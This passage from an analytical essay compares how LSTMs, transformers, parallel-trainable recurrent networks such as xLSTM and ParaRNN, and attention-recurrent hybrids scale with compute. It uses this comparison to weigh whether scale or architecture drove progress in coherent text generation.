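The transformers' curves are steeper, so their lead widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The exponents show how quickly this multiple grows. Suppose an LSTM trained with computation $C$ does as well as a modern transformer trained with $C/f$. Setting the two curves equal gives

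$$f \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

Most improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested seemed to save about the same fraction of computation at any scale. Replacing an older training method with a newer one called AdamW, for example, saved about 40 percent in one test, and the saving didn't appear to grow. A model trained with the older method can always catch up by using a fixed multiple of the computation. But the multiple an LSTM needs to match a transformer keeps rising with scale, so the share of progress that came from architecture depends on how much computation is used.

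It also explains why Hestness and colleagues saw hardly any effect of design on the slope in 2017, because they compared recurrent networks only with each other. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found almost the same slope for old and new transformers. The slope differed between recurrent networks and transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of notable models in 2017 and estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. At 2023 budgets, they estimate a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer. They attribute 72 percent of all progress in training efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch.

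These figures allow a rough guess at how well an LSTM would have done with the computation used to train the largest GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 trained on the same text with about a thirteenth of the parameters, so it probably used about a fifteenth of the computation. Its sample had a Civil War deserter from New York going "home to England". If an LSTM needs at least 29 times as much computation as a transformer to do equally well, one trained with as much computation as the largest GPT-2 would have predicted text less well than the smallest.

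However, this means applying results from very small networks to one at least 50 times larger, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their own extrapolation depends on the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents. They estimated total progress by 2023 at 3,360-fold, but changing that difference by a quarter in either direction gave estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A less careful way of making the change gave a range from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold.

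Two details of the set-up could also bias the comparison, in opposite directions. The passages were only 128 tokens long, about 90 words, which hides any advantage transformers have further into a text. But the LSTM's training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens, as was common in its time, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs. They accept that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap.

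### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Several recurrent networks now keep up with transformers at large sizes, which suggests that recurrence itself is not the problem. They caught up only after researchers changed how the networks compute their state.

In an LSTM, each new state depends on the old one through a curved function such as tanh, so the computer has to finish one step before it starts the next. Many newer designs, such as Mamba, drop the curve from this part of the network:

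$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t$$

Now each step only multiplies the old state and adds a new term. A computer can therefore combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one remains. For 1,024 tokens, this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. The network is still recurrent when it generates text, but it trains in parallel, as a transformer does.

The largest comparison is between standard transformers and xLSTM, an extended version of the LSTM. Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, also helped develop xLSTM. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 672 training runs, with networks of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens of text. For the same amount of computation, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer across almost the whole range of computation tested, which spanned nearly five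 orders of magnitude.

The xLSTM did better mostly because it could be larger for the same total computation. When each network had the best balance of size and training text for the computation available, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size performed about equally well. But a recurrent layer needs less computation than attention, especially on long texts, so the xLSTM's advantage grew with the length of the context.

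Beck and colleagues measured only loss, not performance on tasks or the quality of long texts. Three of the five researchers, including Hochreiter, also work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that good language models need attention.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) came closer to reviving the original LSTM. In *ParaRNN*, they kept the nonlinear functions but computed the states in parallel. Their program guesses the states for all positions at once, checks how far each is from what the previous state implies, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states one by one.

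They could then train networks of about 7 billion parameters. On the same text, the LSTM variant reached a perplexity of 9.16 and a variant of the gated recurrent unit 9.19, against 9.55 for a transformer. Mamba2, a recurrent design without the nonlinear step, had the lowest perplexity, 8.62. The LSTM variant also did slightly better than the transformer on most tests of ability. The main exception was WinoGrande, a larger successor to the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns, on which the LSTM variant got 58 to 59 percent right and the transformer about 61 percent.

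The LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues tested fell further behind as it grew, but this result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs, because the two LSTMs have little in common beyond their gates. Gundlach and colleagues tested a single layer of the kind people used in 2017. Danieli and colleagues simplified their LSTM so that the numbers in the state no longer mix with each other from step to step. They also put it in a transformer in place of attention and added parts from Mamba.

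The experiments suggest that the older networks did worse because of how they trained and the components around the recurrent part, at least as much as because of recurrence itself. Danieli and colleagues blame the training, calling the step-by-step computation "a fundamental barrier to scaling". If they are right, the transformer's most important feature in 2017 was that it could use so much computation. But that doesn't explain everything, because Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs did as well as transformers early in the context and fell behind only later.

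### Why most new designs keep some attention

Recurrent networks still have trouble with exact recall because their state has a fixed size. *Mamba-3* (2026) therefore predicts that researchers will mainly use recurrent layers in hybrids, which also contain attention layers, and tests a hybrid with five recurrent layers for every attention layer. Several developers have already trained large hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H.

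The cleanest large test comes from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo 3, the institute's existing transformer with about 7 billion parameters, with a hybrid that replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones and was trained in almost the same way. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49 percent fewer tokens, and the same loss on web text after 35 percent fewer. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method for handling long texts.

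Merrill and colleagues removed attention layers that could only look back over a limited window and kept the ones with a longer reach. Their experiment shows that recurrence can replace short-range attention, but not that a model can do without attention altogether.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, then looked at which words each model predicts better. The hybrid gave the correct word a higher probability in most categories, by about 4 percent for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and by about 2 percent for words such as "of" and "the". Its advantage nearly vanished when the text repeated an earlier phrase, which a model can copy.

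They also built small tests, three of which are relevant to what 2015's networks could do. In one, the model reads about two people with different roles and genders, followed by filler, and must then produce the right pronoun for one of them. In another, it reads about two things with different attributes and must later identify which has a given attribute. The hybrid did better on both. In the third, the model must match an opening bracket with the right closing one after up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and the pure transformer did better.

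This almost reverses what people expected in 2015. Goldberg had been impressed that a recurrent network could close brackets, while Karpathy and colleagues had suggested attention as the way to remember a character like Mary. It now looks as if attention is best at retrieving an exact earlier item and recurrence at tracking who is who as the text changes, and a coherent paragraph needs both abilities. In smaller experiments by Li and Merrill, a purely recurrent model was worse than models with attention at copying from earlier text, so attention was still a good suggestion for recalling Mary's name.

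### What Radford remembered

GPT-2's developers have described the switch to transformers as a turning point. Radford told WIRED (2023) that he had made more progress in two weeks with the transformer than in the previous two years. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that discussed the article, emphasizes that Sutskever recognized the transformer's value immediately. In 2011, Sutskever had hoped that brute force might be enough for recurrent networks, so his quick acceptance of the transformer suggests that he saw it as a way to make brute force work.

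Radford's remark carries some weight because he had led the work on the alternative, the large recurrent network trained on Amazon reviews. A larger amount of text is unlikely to explain whatever improved in those two weeks. According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), the first GPT was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure. Even at 100,000 words each, that comes to around 4 billion characters, about a tenth of the text in the reviews.

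But books are also much better than product reviews for learning how one event leads to another, so the kind of text may have helped. The progress Radford remembered was probably on the language tasks the first GPT became known for, not on coherent writing. He was also speaking about six years later, when the outcome was known, and successful people tend to remember such moments as more sudden than they were. His testimony supports the experiments but is weak evidence on its own.

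### Scale, architecture or both

A forecaster who said "scale" in 2015 was right that networks had to become much larger, as the different sizes of GPT-2 show with the design held constant. But most people who said it were thinking of larger recurrent networks, and that forecast was less accurate. The LSTM's loss kept falling in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so they don't show that scaling up recurrent networks would have failed, but it would have been slow and expensive.

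Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the computation used for notable models grows about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, laboratories would need about two and a half years to make up a 29-fold disadvantage and about four to make up a 352-fold one. As a rough estimate, then, an LSTM would have matched GPT-2 between 2021 and 2023. The delay could have been longer, because step-by-step training is hard to spread over many processors. It could also have been shorter, because somebody might have found a way to train recurrent networks in parallel sooner if transformers hadn't made the problem less urgent.

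"Architecture" was also a good but incomplete answer. At small budgets, the transformer's advantage was modest, and a small transformer wrote badly too. Forecasters who named attention picked the right mechanism for 2019, and most of the newest designs still include some of it. However, the results for xLSTM and the Apple networks suggest that attention wasn't the only possible route to coherent prose. Like the transformer, these designs train on all positions of a text at once. Karpathy and Olah, who both singled out attention in 2015, didn't give this as a reason to want a new design.

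The best forecast was that better designs and larger networks would both matter, but it deserves little credit on its own because it could hardly have been wrong. A more useful forecast would have added that a better design helps more as networks grow. Few people could have known this in 2015, because showing it takes a series of training runs with different amounts of compute, and researchers then mostly compared designs at one or two small sizes.
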